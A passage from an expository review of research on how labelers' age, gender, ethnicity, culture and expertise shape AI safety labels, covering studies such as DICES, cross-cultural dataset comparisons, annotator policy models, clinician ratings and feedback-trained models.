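Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel models to both parts together, covering 252 labelers, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 verdicts. Their analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, with probabilities attached. They first removed 31 people as unreliable. One warning sign was disagreeing with other labelers unusually often, so this filter, like the agreement tests used in hiring, could remove sincere dissenters. The researchers reviewed the flagged labelers by hand before excluding anyone,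 which may have reduced the number of sincere dissenters removed.

Age had the clearest effect. With each step from Gen Z to millennials to Gen X and older, the odds of a more unsafe rating fell by about 35%, with a 95% interval from 23% to 45%. (Two sentences in the paper give the opposite direction. They appear to be a slip, since the estimates, the plot and the discussion all have younger labelers flagging more.)

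Race and gender mattered in combination. Homan and colleagues report odds ratios for giving a more unsafe rating, where 1 means no difference from White men. The ratio for East Asian labelers is 0.87, the ratio for women is 1.27, and an extra term for being both is 0.47. Their product is about 0.52, so East Asian women had roughly half the odds that White men had of giving a more unsafe rating. A model that treated race and gender separately would not have shown how far East Asian women differed from East Asian men. The product for South Asian women is about 2.5, but their extra term of 1.56 could be chance, since its interval of 0.87 to 2.83 includes 1.

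Another problem with the South Asian estimate is that the model has a term for race but none for country. More than half of the DICES-990 labelers were in India, presumably including most of the South Asians, so the difference may have as much to do with living in India as with ethnicity.

Some combinations contain very few labelers. Only ten labelers identified as Indigenous, a category that included Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. Homan and colleagues estimate that having no education beyond high school roughly tripled the odds of a more unsafe rating for this group, relative to its effect for White labelers. The interval, 0.8 to 15.7, is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Some researchers hope to avoid false positives by using a multilevel model to pull the estimates for unusual combinations toward the average. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand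 Intersectionality*, a simulation study, warns that this protection depends on assumptions that are likely to fail.

The model also uses the same group effects for every item, so they can hide disagreements about particular items. In one DICES conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user got back. Sixteen of 23 Black labelers (70%) called this unsafe, compared with 9 of 25 White labelers (36%). Across the whole dataset, however, the simpler of Homan and colleagues' models shows no clear difference between Black and White labelers. Older labelers were also more likely than younger ones to flag this conversation, the reverse of the overall trend.

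Given the history of lynching in the United States, a real difference between Black and White labelers is plausible here, but the numbers alone don't prove it. With groups this small, a gap that wide would appear by luck in about one conversation in 50, or about seven of the 350 in DICES-350. A model can allow for group differences on particular conversations by giving each group a separate effect on each one. Homan and colleagues describe this option, but the models they report don't use it.

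### One test on eight datasets

A single dataset, especially one with only two countries, can't show whether culture matters apart from age, gender and ethnicity. Saakyan and colleagues therefore looked for every safety dataset that records both the labelers' demographics and some indication of where they come from. They found 1,062 candidate records by following citations from well-known datasets and searching the major AI conferences, and eight datasets qualified.

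To measure culture, the researchers assigned each labeler's country to a cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries along two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation. Zones don't always follow geography. The Latin American zone, for example, includes the Philippines.

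Adding the cultural zone to a model that already included demographics improved the model in six of the eight datasets, after a correction for running several tests.

| Dataset | What people judged | Labelers | Average labelers per item | Did culture improve the model? | Fall in between-labeler variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | 32 | No | None |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 3 | Yes | 18.5% |
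| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,300 | 1 | Yes | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 52 | Yes | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 18 | No | 2.1% |
| D3 | Offensive language | 4,300 | 30 | Yes | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Toxic language | 1,000 | 26 | Yes | 1.1% |
| Severity | Seriousness of harmful topics | 1,400 | 742 | Yes | 3.2% |

The average fall is 4.6% over all eight datasets and 2.7% without CulturalFrames. In CulturalFrames, labelers from each culture rated their own set of images, so an apparent difference between cultures may be a difference between images. PRISM has a similar weakness, because each person rated only their own conversations. The other four positive results are better evidence, because people from different countries judged the same items.

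The two negative results have plausible explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of the labelers belonged to one cultural zone, which left almost no one to compare them with. DIVE's labelers were born in many countries but all lived in Britain or the United States. Demographics did improve the model for DIVE, reducing between-labeler variance by 8.9%. This fits the conclusion of *Whose View of Safety?* that demographics are a useful proxy for different views of harm.

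Culture might also change how other traits relate to labeling, so that younger annotators flag more than older ones in one zone and less in another. Saakyan and colleagues found evidence of this only in D3. D3 has the most labels of the eight datasets and is the only one with age and gender balanced within each zone, so the effect may have been undetectable in the others.

### Items that only one culture calls unsafe

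Saakyan and colleagues also asked how many items a culturally narrow pool would get wrong. They divided the map into four quadrants because few items had enough labelers from each of the smaller zones. They call an item *culturally sensitive* if exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe, because a pool without that quadrant would label it safe.

The calculation starts with the number of labelers in quadrant $q$ who rated the item, $n_q$, and the number who called it unsafe, $k_q$. A quadrant counts only if it has at least three labelers and they aren't all of one gender or one age group. In two of the six datasets that allow this analysis, they also can't all be of one ethnicity. With few labelers, the observed share is a poor guide to the quadrant's true rate of flagging, $\theta_q$. The method therefore treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand and updates on the labels,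 which gives

$$\theta_q \sim \text{Beta}(1 + k_q,\; 1 + n_q - k_q), \qquad p_q = P(\theta_q > 0.5).$$

Here $p_q$ is the probability that a majority of the quadrant would call the item unsafe. The item's score for quadrant $q$ is the probability that $q$ would object and every other valid quadrant $r$ would not:

$$S_q = p_q \prod_{r \neq q} (1 - p_r).$$

An item is culturally sensitive if this score exceeds 0.5 for one quadrant.

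One item in D3 is an angry comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". None of the eight labelers from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. When everyone in a quadrant flags an item, $p_q$ works out as $1 - (1/2)^{n_q+1}$, which for five people is $1 - 1/64$, or 0.984. When nobody does, it is $(1/2)^{n_q+1}$, which for eight people is $1/512$, or 0.002. The score for the traditional quadrant is therefore

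$$S = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{64}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{512}\right) \approx 0.98 .$$

By this measure, 13.9% of the items in DIVE were culturally sensitive, as were 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate and 10.9% in D3. The rate was 3% in Severity, which has only 66 items. Saakyan and colleagues summarize the rate as roughly 10%. In more than half of the cases, the quadrant with traditional and survival values was the one that objected. The 10% is a share of all items tested, most of which other labelers considered safe, so it doesn't mean a narrow pool would miss 10% of unsafe content.

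Chance probably accounts for part of that figure. Suppose everyone in two quadrants has the same 30% chance of flagging an item, so there is no cultural difference. With three labelers in each quadrant, the item would still count as culturally sensitive about 17% of the time. This would happen, for instance, if two of the three labelers in one quadrant flagged it and none in the other did, which gives a score of 0.64. Most items in these datasets have more labelers than that, which makes such errors less likely when opinion is far from evenly split. But an item that half the people in each quadrant would flag has a 20 to 30% chance of counting as culturally sensitive however many people label it.

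Saakyan and colleagues found that the rate falls to about 3% when an item needs a score above 0.7 to count. That is the safer figure, though chance can produce some of those scores too. Shuffling the labelers between quadrants at random and counting again would help estimate how many. The method can also undercount, because it ignores items that two quadrants reject and two accept, and because most of the datasets have few or no labelers from at least one quadrant.

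### Predicting a person's labels from their group

Seven of the 23 Black labelers did not call the lynching-tree conversation unsafe. Anyone who assumed that a particular Black labeler had called it unsafe would have been wrong almost a third of the time. That assumption treats a group's average as a fact about each member, a mistake statisticians call the *ecological fallacy*.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing people's demographic groups helps a model predict their labels. They trained a model on about 112,000 judgments of whether online comments were toxic, made by 5,002 Americans, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. These groups did no better than groups assigned at random as a control. On F1, a 100-point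 measure that penalizes both missed and false flags, the model scored 62.23 for women's labels without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones.

The model already had about 20 labels from each person, so this result shows only that group membership adds little to a record of someone's own behavior. The experiment didn't test how useful group membership is when no such record exists.

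Two years later, several of the same researchers tested that case in *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on about 147,000 labels from five tasks, including DICES-350. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the labeler's age, gender, race and education, an ID number, or both. When the test used new texts but labelers from the training data, the traits helped somewhat and the ID number helped much more. Adding the traits to the ID number gave no further improvement. When the labelers were also new, the traits gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

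The gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, which let the model use those traits to recognize the individual. It had learned little about what groups such as older women tend to find unsafe.

Demographics also played a small role in judgments of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) fitted a multilevel model to these judgments and found that demographics accounted for about 8% of the variance, while the content of the tweet mattered far more. Each tweet had only six labelers, and the researchers left out groups that made up less than 2% of the pool, so the figure doesn't show how much demographics matter for small minorities. The 8% is a share of all the variation in the labels, while Saakyan and colleagues' 5% is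 a share of the differences between labelers, so the two aren't directly comparable.

How much demographics matter also depends on the task. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that sends each prediction through different subnetworks depending on the labeler's traits. It did well on toxicity, offensive language and conversations between doctors and patients, where ratings varied strongly with age. A simpler language model did better on the DICES safety data, where ratings were only weakly linked to demographics.

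In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) dispute the 2023 result. They argue that a separate output layer for each person can't learn much from 20 labels, and that looking at one trait at a time is too crude. Their models used each person's full combination of education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality, along with a few other details. On hate speech, their best model reached an F1 of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for a model with a separate layer for each person. On toxic comments from the same data source as the 2023 study, the scores were 0.65 and 0.54.

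These gains are substantial, but they may come from the name-tag effect. Zhang and Çöltekin tested on new texts but let the same people appear in the training and test data. By their counts, all but one of the 2,263 hate speech labelers in the test data were also in the training data, as were about two-thirds of the toxicity labelers. Six traits with five categories each allow 15,625 combinations, so many of these people probably had a combination that no other labeler shared. The text-only model is also a weak comparison, because it learned from majority labels but had to predict individual ones.

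Testing the rich combinations on people absent from the model's training data would do a lot to settle the question. If the gains remained, politics might explain much of them, since neither of the earlier experiments included it and it is closer to an opinion than to a demographic trait.

### How a small effect can change a verdict

Group membership can be nearly useless for predicting how individuals label and still determine what a cost model learns, because the model learns from totals. Suppose strictness follows a bell curve within each of two equally large groups, and group membership explains 5% of the overall variance. The group averages are then about 0.45 standard deviations apart. If an item leaves people of average strictness undecided, 41% of the lenient group and 59% of the strict group will flag it.

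Guessing each person's answer from their group would be right 59% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin, yet the majorities of the two groups disagree. With the group shares from the earlier cost-model example, about 45% of a pool that is 80% lenient would flag the item, so it would pass. In a target population that is 40% lenient, about 52% would flag it, so it would be rejected. Occasional careless answers would narrow the gap between the groups, but the two majorities would still disagree.

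The difference hardly matters for items far from the cut-off. If only people two standard deviations stricter than average would object to an item, about 1% of the lenient group and 3% of the strict group will flag it. How much a 5% effect matters in practice therefore depends on how many items are close to the cut-off. A safety dataset made of deliberate provocations probably has more of these than ordinary chatbot conversations do.

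### How many people each group needs

Detecting a small difference between groups takes many labelers. For an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.45 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 78 labelers in each group, even if everyone labels enough items to measure their strictness accurately. With the 25 White and 23 Black labelers in DICES-350, the chance is about one in three. If a study of that size finds no difference between two groups, that is weak evidence that they agree.

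A similar problem arises when a developer adds only a few people from a missing group to a pool. If 70% of a group would object to an item, a single member will let it through 30% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 members will let it through about 8% of the time. Homan and colleagues recommend that developers on a tight budget have each person label fewer items and spend the savings on more labelers per item.

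Studying combinations of traits requires many more labelers. Three age groups, two genders and the map's eight cultural zones make 48 combinations, so a study with 78 people in each would need 3,744 labelers. Of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues found, only D3 has that many.

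## Telling a difference in values from a misread instruction or a difference in expertise

Two groups can label the same conversations differently even if they agree about what is acceptable. One group may have misunderstood the task, filled a gap in the instructions differently, or known a fact that the other didn't. A multilevel model can't distinguish these explanations, because its data include only who gave which label.

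An invented example shows how a misunderstanding can look like a difference in values. Suppose the instructions ask labelers to judge only the chatbot's reply. Everyone would call 20% of the replies unsafe, but would call 80% of the whole conversations unsafe, because the users were trying to provoke the chatbot. In group A, 10% of the labelers judge the whole conversation by mistake, and in group B 30% do. The groups then flag

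$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38 .$$

That is a 12-point gap between people with identical values. A developer who gave group B more weight would make the cost model stricter by copying a mistake.

### Turning a labeler's choices into rules

Researchers could ask labelers to explain every label, but that is expensive, and people are often wrong about why they made a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead infer each labeler's rules from the labels alone. They call the result an *Annotator Policy Model*.

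To make a list of concepts, the researchers first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list the words and phrases that mattered for safety in texts from BeaverTails. They then removed near-duplicates and merged related entries, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Each text is represented as a row of 483 zeros and ones, with a one for each concept close enough in meaning to the text, which gives about ten ones per text. The concepts record what a text mentions but not whether the mention is harmful, so if two labelers disagree about a text, the difference has to appear in their rules.

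The next step is to fit a simple model to one labeler's labels. In one version, each concept has a weight of zero or more, and the model flags a text if the weights of the concepts in it reach a threshold. In the other, the model is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and it flags a text that satisfies any of them. Both versions treat a text as safe unless it contains something that counts against it. This excludes absurd policies such as "unsafe because it doesn't mention food".

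The last step compares two labelers by listing the rules that one has and the other lacks. To test this, Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o label texts once as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and once as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The rules found only in Alice's model were about drugs, and those found only in Bob's were about weapons.

Real policies are harder to recover. On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the rule lists reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels given by five language models. But they caught only 47% to 78% of the texts those models had flagged, so a rule list can miss half of what a labeler objects to. The rules in the lists do seem to matter, because when the researchers had GPT-4o edit flagged texts to remove the concepts behind the flag, the rules matched the original labeler's verdict on most of the edited versions.

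### Misread instructions and unclear policy in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then studied human labelers, using the labels in DICES-350. Their old list of concepts couldn't distinguish what the user did from what the chatbot did, so they built a new one with entries such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question. They fitted a rule list to each labeler's labels and compared it with one fitted to "gold" labels from safety experts.

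Some labelers flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful and the chatbot replied safely. The task was to judge the reply, so Oesterling and colleagues treat these flags as a misreading of the instructions.

Other labelers objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Still others objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics, which could encourage the user to continue. Both kinds of reply have a gold label of "safe," but the policy doesn't clearly cover either, so these labelers had to use their own judgment. They disagreed with the experts but weren't necessarily mistaken.

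The developer could add a sentence saying that changing the subject is acceptable. Labels would probably converge, but people who thought that changing the subject was a weak response to racism, say, wouldn't have changed their minds. As Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, clarifying a policy often means choosing between values, so it's hard to separate unclear wording from a real difference in norms. Agreement after a clarification shows that labelers can follow the new sentence, and it's worth recording their earlier labels too.

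### Comparing the rules of groups

The researchers fitted a rule list to each group's majority labels. The millennials' list included a rule that was missing for Generation X and older labelers. It flags a conversation as unsafe if it contains false claims presented as fact and the chatbot is kind and changes the subject. In one such conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials called this unsafe, while older labelers were more likely to accept it.

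One rule applied to college-educated labelers but not to those with a high school education or less. It matched a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which the college-educated group considered unsafe and the other group considered safe. But the rule also requires the chatbot to have refused the user, which doesn't seem to fit a conversation where it recommended tea. A language model assigned the concepts to the conversations, and cases like this suggest that someone should check those assignments before relying on a rule.

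Two rule lists can differ even when the groups behave alike, because different rules can pick out the same conversations. Oesterling and colleagues therefore calculate how many of the actual disagreements a group's own rules account for, which they call the *unique rule contribution*:

$$\text{URC}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[A=1,\; B=0,\; f^{A\setminus B}=1,\; f^{A\cap B}=0\big]}{\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[A=1,\; B=0\big]} .$$

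The denominator is the number of conversations in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that group A calls unsafe and group B calls safe. The numerator is how many of those satisfy a rule found only in A's list ($f^{A\setminus B}=1$) and no rule found in both lists ($f^{A\cap B}=0$). If A flags 40 conversations that B accepts, and 24 of them meet the numerator's condition, the URC is 0.6.

The researchers found that groups' own rules tended to apply where the groups disagreed. URC was low in some comparisons, such as those between White labelers and other groups, where the extra rules were often just another way of catching conversations that both groups flagged. Because URC counts only disagreements, a high score shows that a rule covers them, but not that it is specific to them. A broad rule that also applies to many conversations both groups consider unsafe can still score well.

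Oesterling and colleagues warn against concluding that a person's age or education causes these views, and against using a group's rules to predict what one member will decide. Their method shows what people disagree about but not why. The college-educated labelers may have known something about coughs that the others didn't, been warier of any medical advice from a chatbot, or understood "unsafe" more broadly. The same rule fits all three explanations, and only the greater wariness is clearly a difference in norms.

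### Harm to the labeler and harm to others

Labelers who understand the task and the policy may still be answering different questions. "Is this harmful?" can mean "Does this harm me?" or "Would this harm someone?" Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analyzed the DIVE image judgments, for which 637 people had answered both questions separately. They rated how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful others would find it, from 0 to 4. The average scores for four groups were:

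| Labelers | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

Women scored images 0.21 points higher than men when asked about themselves, but only 0.08 points higher when asked about others. The gap between Black and White labelers fell from 0.39 to 0.19. *Whose View of Safety?* also reports this narrowing as a drop from 0.57 to 0.53 in the probability that a Black labeler would give a higher score than a White one, where 0.5 means no difference.

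Most safety tasks ask a single question and don't specify whose harm counts, so the same people with the same opinions could produce a gap between men and women in either direction. Based on these averages, men would look stricter by 0.15 points if they had others in mind and women had themselves in mind. If it were the other way round, women would look stricter by 0.44 points.

Asking about both kinds of harm still leaves some ambiguity because the question didn't say who the "others" were. Some labelers may have pictured the general public, while some may have pictured a particular minority. Wang and colleagues also tested whether women gave higher scores because many of the images showed women. They removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images, and the difference between men's and women's answers hardly changed. They found a similar result for non-White labelers when they removed 200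 images related to race and nationality. The group differences therefore don't come only from people reacting to pictures of their own group, though their experiences could still affect their judgments more generally.

Labelers' comments on these images also show a mistake much like the one in DICES. They were supposed to prioritize the image, but some judged the prompt behind it, noting for example that the prompt was racist and the picture was not. Some also took a badly drawn face as a sign of pain. A developer who saw only the scores would mistake this for sensitivity to violence, when the cause was a flaw in the image generator.

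Whether to ask labelers about their own reactions or other people's depends on what the labels are for. A developer who wants to know how a system affects its users should ask labelers about their own reactions and recruit a pool that resembles the users. Asking about other people's reactions produces guesses, and groups may agree in their guesses even when their own reactions differ.

### What agreement figures measure

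Expertise is another possible reason for a gap, but studies of specialists use several measures of agreement that aren't comparable. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two people give the same label. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how AI evaluations report reliability, points out that the 72–77% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors has no correction for chance. Cohen's kappa makes this correction:

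$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two people would reach by labeling at random in the same proportions. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, then 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. If nearly everything is safe and chance would produce 70%, the same 75% gives only 0.17.

The word "expert" also needs checking. *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of 19,422 YouTube videos, has labels from "domain experts" who were ten communication and media students trained on the project's list of harms. They agreed well on categories of harm (kappa of 0.76), which is evidence that they were trained well on the list but doesn't show that someone with professional knowledge would choose the same labels.

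In other studies, experts are people trained in a company's safety policy. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compared five such raters per image with about 32 people from a demographically balanced pool. A majority of the policy raters considered 25% of the images safe that the larger pool considered unsafe, and the disagreement was greatest for images involving bias. In the text conversations of DICES, by contrast, the policy experts had called more things unsafe than the public did. Policy training therefore doesn't make people uniformly stricter or more lenient.

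The 25% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary images, because the researchers favored images on which the policy raters disagreed. The comparison also used the higher of each person's two harm scores, while the policy raters gave a single verdict. Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, so Wang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of knowing the policy from the effect of those raters' backgrounds.

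### Clinicians and the public

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating professional training in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. Two raters recruited from a university counseling program and 94 American adults then judged replies from the same set. Both groups looked for comfort, attempts to offer another way of seeing the situation, and *endorsement*, meaning agreement with the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. A reply can sound kind and still reinforce an interpretation that keeps someone distressed.

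About three members of the public rated each reply. Their majority vote caught 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both counseling-trained raters had identified. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The public raters also found replies written as a friend about as helpful as those written as a therapist, although the friend replies contained more endorsement. A developer who collected only helpfulness ratings would have missed the difference in endorsement.

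The counseling-trained raters didn't fully agree with each other either. Their kappa was 0.80 for comfort and 0.69 for offering another view, but only 0.40 for endorsement. The public's 60% is based only on the 30 instances where the trained raters agreed, so it leaves out the cases they found doubtful.

We can't attribute the whole gap to clinical training either. The public worked from simplified instructions, and some of them may have missed endorsement because they didn't understand what to look for. Two language models with the full instructions matched the trained raters' average on endorsement more closely (kappas of 0.63 and 0.65) than the public's average did (0.41). This suggests that clearer instructions or more practice might close some of the gap without hiring clinicians, though Chi and colleagues didn't test that.

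### How often specialists disagree

Physicians often disagree even when they apply a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of the judgments were "met", chance would produce about 65% agreement, so the kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.37.

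Hardly any of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels and differences between criteria for 15.8%, with the rest specific to the case. Medical difficulty didn't explain the disagreement either. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty and on 13.4% of those where the medicine was unsettled. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out information that somebody could have supplied.

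A physician who isn't told whether a patient is pregnant, for example, has to guess, and another may guess differently. More context would help with cases like this, but a larger or more diverse panel would not. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from physicians who would have judged the same case differently a week later.

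Psychiatrists using broader scales differed more systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After practicing with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor.

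The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply was clear enough about the limits of an AI system. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement, was −0.203, so they agreed less than they would have by labeling at random.

Interviews explained why C's scores averaged 2.1 and A's averaged 3.8. C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI system and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or what help is available. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A cost model trained on the midpoint, about 3, would learn a standard that neither of them holds.

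Jafari and colleagues conclude that more discussion wouldn't resolve such disagreements, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. That seems right about the philosophies but less so about the labels. If the scale had said that a top score requires an explicit reminder, A and C could probably have applied it consistently while still disagreeing about whether the requirement is a good one. Their disagreement reflects both an unclear policy and a difference in norms, and with a clearer scale, whoever wrote it would have had to decide whether to require the reminder.

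The ratings of potential harm are harder to interpret. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but elsewhere says that higher harm scores mean more harm, so C's averages of over 4.7 could mean that C considered the replies very safe or very dangerous. The finding about reminders doesn't depend on this, since the interviews confirm what C meant. The study also can't show how common each philosophy is in the profession, because it included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States.

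The contrast with HealthBench may come partly from the type of question, since a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for a quality such as empathy.

### When expertise corrects an error

When evidence can settle a question, such as whether a dose is lethal, a specialist's label corrects an error. If most people in a representative pool get the answer wrong, weighting their labels by age or culture won't fix it.

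Whether a chatbot should have to remind people that it isn't a therapist is a question of both expertise and values. Psychiatrists know more than the public about what tends to happen to patients, which is relevant evidence. But the answer also depends on how to weigh the risk of false reassurance against the risk of driving away someone who has nobody else to talk to. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, caregivers and peer support workers may weigh these risks differently. Replacing the public's labels with psychiatrists' labels would therefore also replace the public's norm with the profession's.

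Agreement among specialists isn't enough to tell the two situations apart. If all three psychiatrists had insisted on a reminder, the requirement would still have been a professional norm. Disagreement is more informative. When specialists who share the relevant facts keep giving different answers, a developer who hires one of them is choosing a side, even if unintentionally.

Many labels combine a question of fact with a question of values, and developers can separate the two. For example, trained raters have an advantage in judging whether a reply endorses a user's account of a quarrel, which is close to a factual matter. Judging whether that endorsement is unsafe depends more on values, because agreeing with someone who really was mistreated may be appropriate, as Chi and colleagues point out. A developer could have specialists mark what a reply does and then ask the target population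 whether that is acceptable.

Specialists can also contribute by writing the instructions. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who apparently weren't specialists then applied the criteria with substantial agreement. This lets a few specialists inform many labels, but the raters' agreement doesn't show that clinicians would have chosen the same labels, so clinicians still need to check a sample.

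### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table's rows are in roughly the order a developer should check them, because rewriting a question costs less than recruiting a new pool. More than one row may apply to the same gap.

| Source of disagreement | What points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Labelers flag safe replies because of what the user wrote | Reword the task, add practice items and relabel |
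| Unclear policy | Labelers who understood the task treat the same kind of reply differently | Decide the case, write it into the policy, and keep the earlier labels as a record of opinion |
| Unstated victim of the harm | The gap changes when the question is about others instead of the labeler | Ask both questions and say who the "others" are |
| Missing context | Even specialists split more often when information is missing | Add the information or allow "can't tell" as an answer |
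| Missing knowledge | Facts outside the labelers' opinions settle the question | Use specialists for that question, or put their knowledge into the instructions |
| Different professional standards | Specialists apply consistent but incompatible standards | Have each specialist state a standard in advance, and report the ratings separately |
| Different norms between groups | The gap remains after the other checks | Keep each group's labels, decide openly whose judgments the system should reflect, and correct the pool to match |

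## Testing whether the difference reaches the trained language model

Two groups of labelers can have different norms and still produce the same chatbot. Training might average the difference away, or the answers that labelers compare might not differ in the way the groups care about. The most direct test is to train two copies of one model, one on feedback from group A and the other on an equal amount of feedback from group B about the same answers. If the copies then respond differently to new prompts, the cause must be either the feedback or chance.

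Two copies of a model trained on data from random halves of a single group would also differ somewhat by chance. Researchers can measure how much by making several such splits. A gap between groups is convincing only if it is larger than the gaps between random halves.

As in comparisons of labels, both groups have to judge the same material. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates OpinionGPT, a model with eleven add-on modules, each trained only on text from one group, such as Germans or conservatives. People in those groups write about different subjects and in different styles, so two modules may differ mostly for those reasons rather than because the groups judge things differently.

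### One model, two groups of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test with real feedback in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers from an uncensored chatbot for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". That gave 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each trait.

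All 1,761 answers were to prompts related to gender. To get a wide range of answers, the researchers sometimes told the chatbot to reply as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

Ali and colleagues merged the five-point ratings into disagree, neutral and agree, then analyzed them with a multilevel model. They report differences between groups as percentage changes in odds. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so if a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was toxic, a comparable man's chance would be about 45%. For emotional awareness, Black participants had 44% higher odds of giving a higher rating than White participants, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but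 that is the figure for sensitivity. Age mattered only for helpfulness, where people aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds of giving a higher rating than those aged 18 to 30.

The researchers made 70 such comparisons, 14 for each trait, and seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four. The conservative result for emotional awareness is the least certain of the seven, since a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 100 comparisons.

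Ali and colleagues ran the training experiment on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions with few or no safety refusals. They trained copies of each by direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons between answers, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated the toxicity of the copies' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not. The last column of the table pools the results for all seven models.

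| Groups compared | Trait | Odds ratio in the ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 for men | 0.035 higher with men's feedback |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 for Black participants | 0.046 lower with Black participants' feedback |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 for conservatives | 0.049 lower with conservatives' feedback |

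A difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in 100 counted as emotionally aware. The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect than the choice between men's and women's ratings. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes, though majority voting also left fewer training examples.

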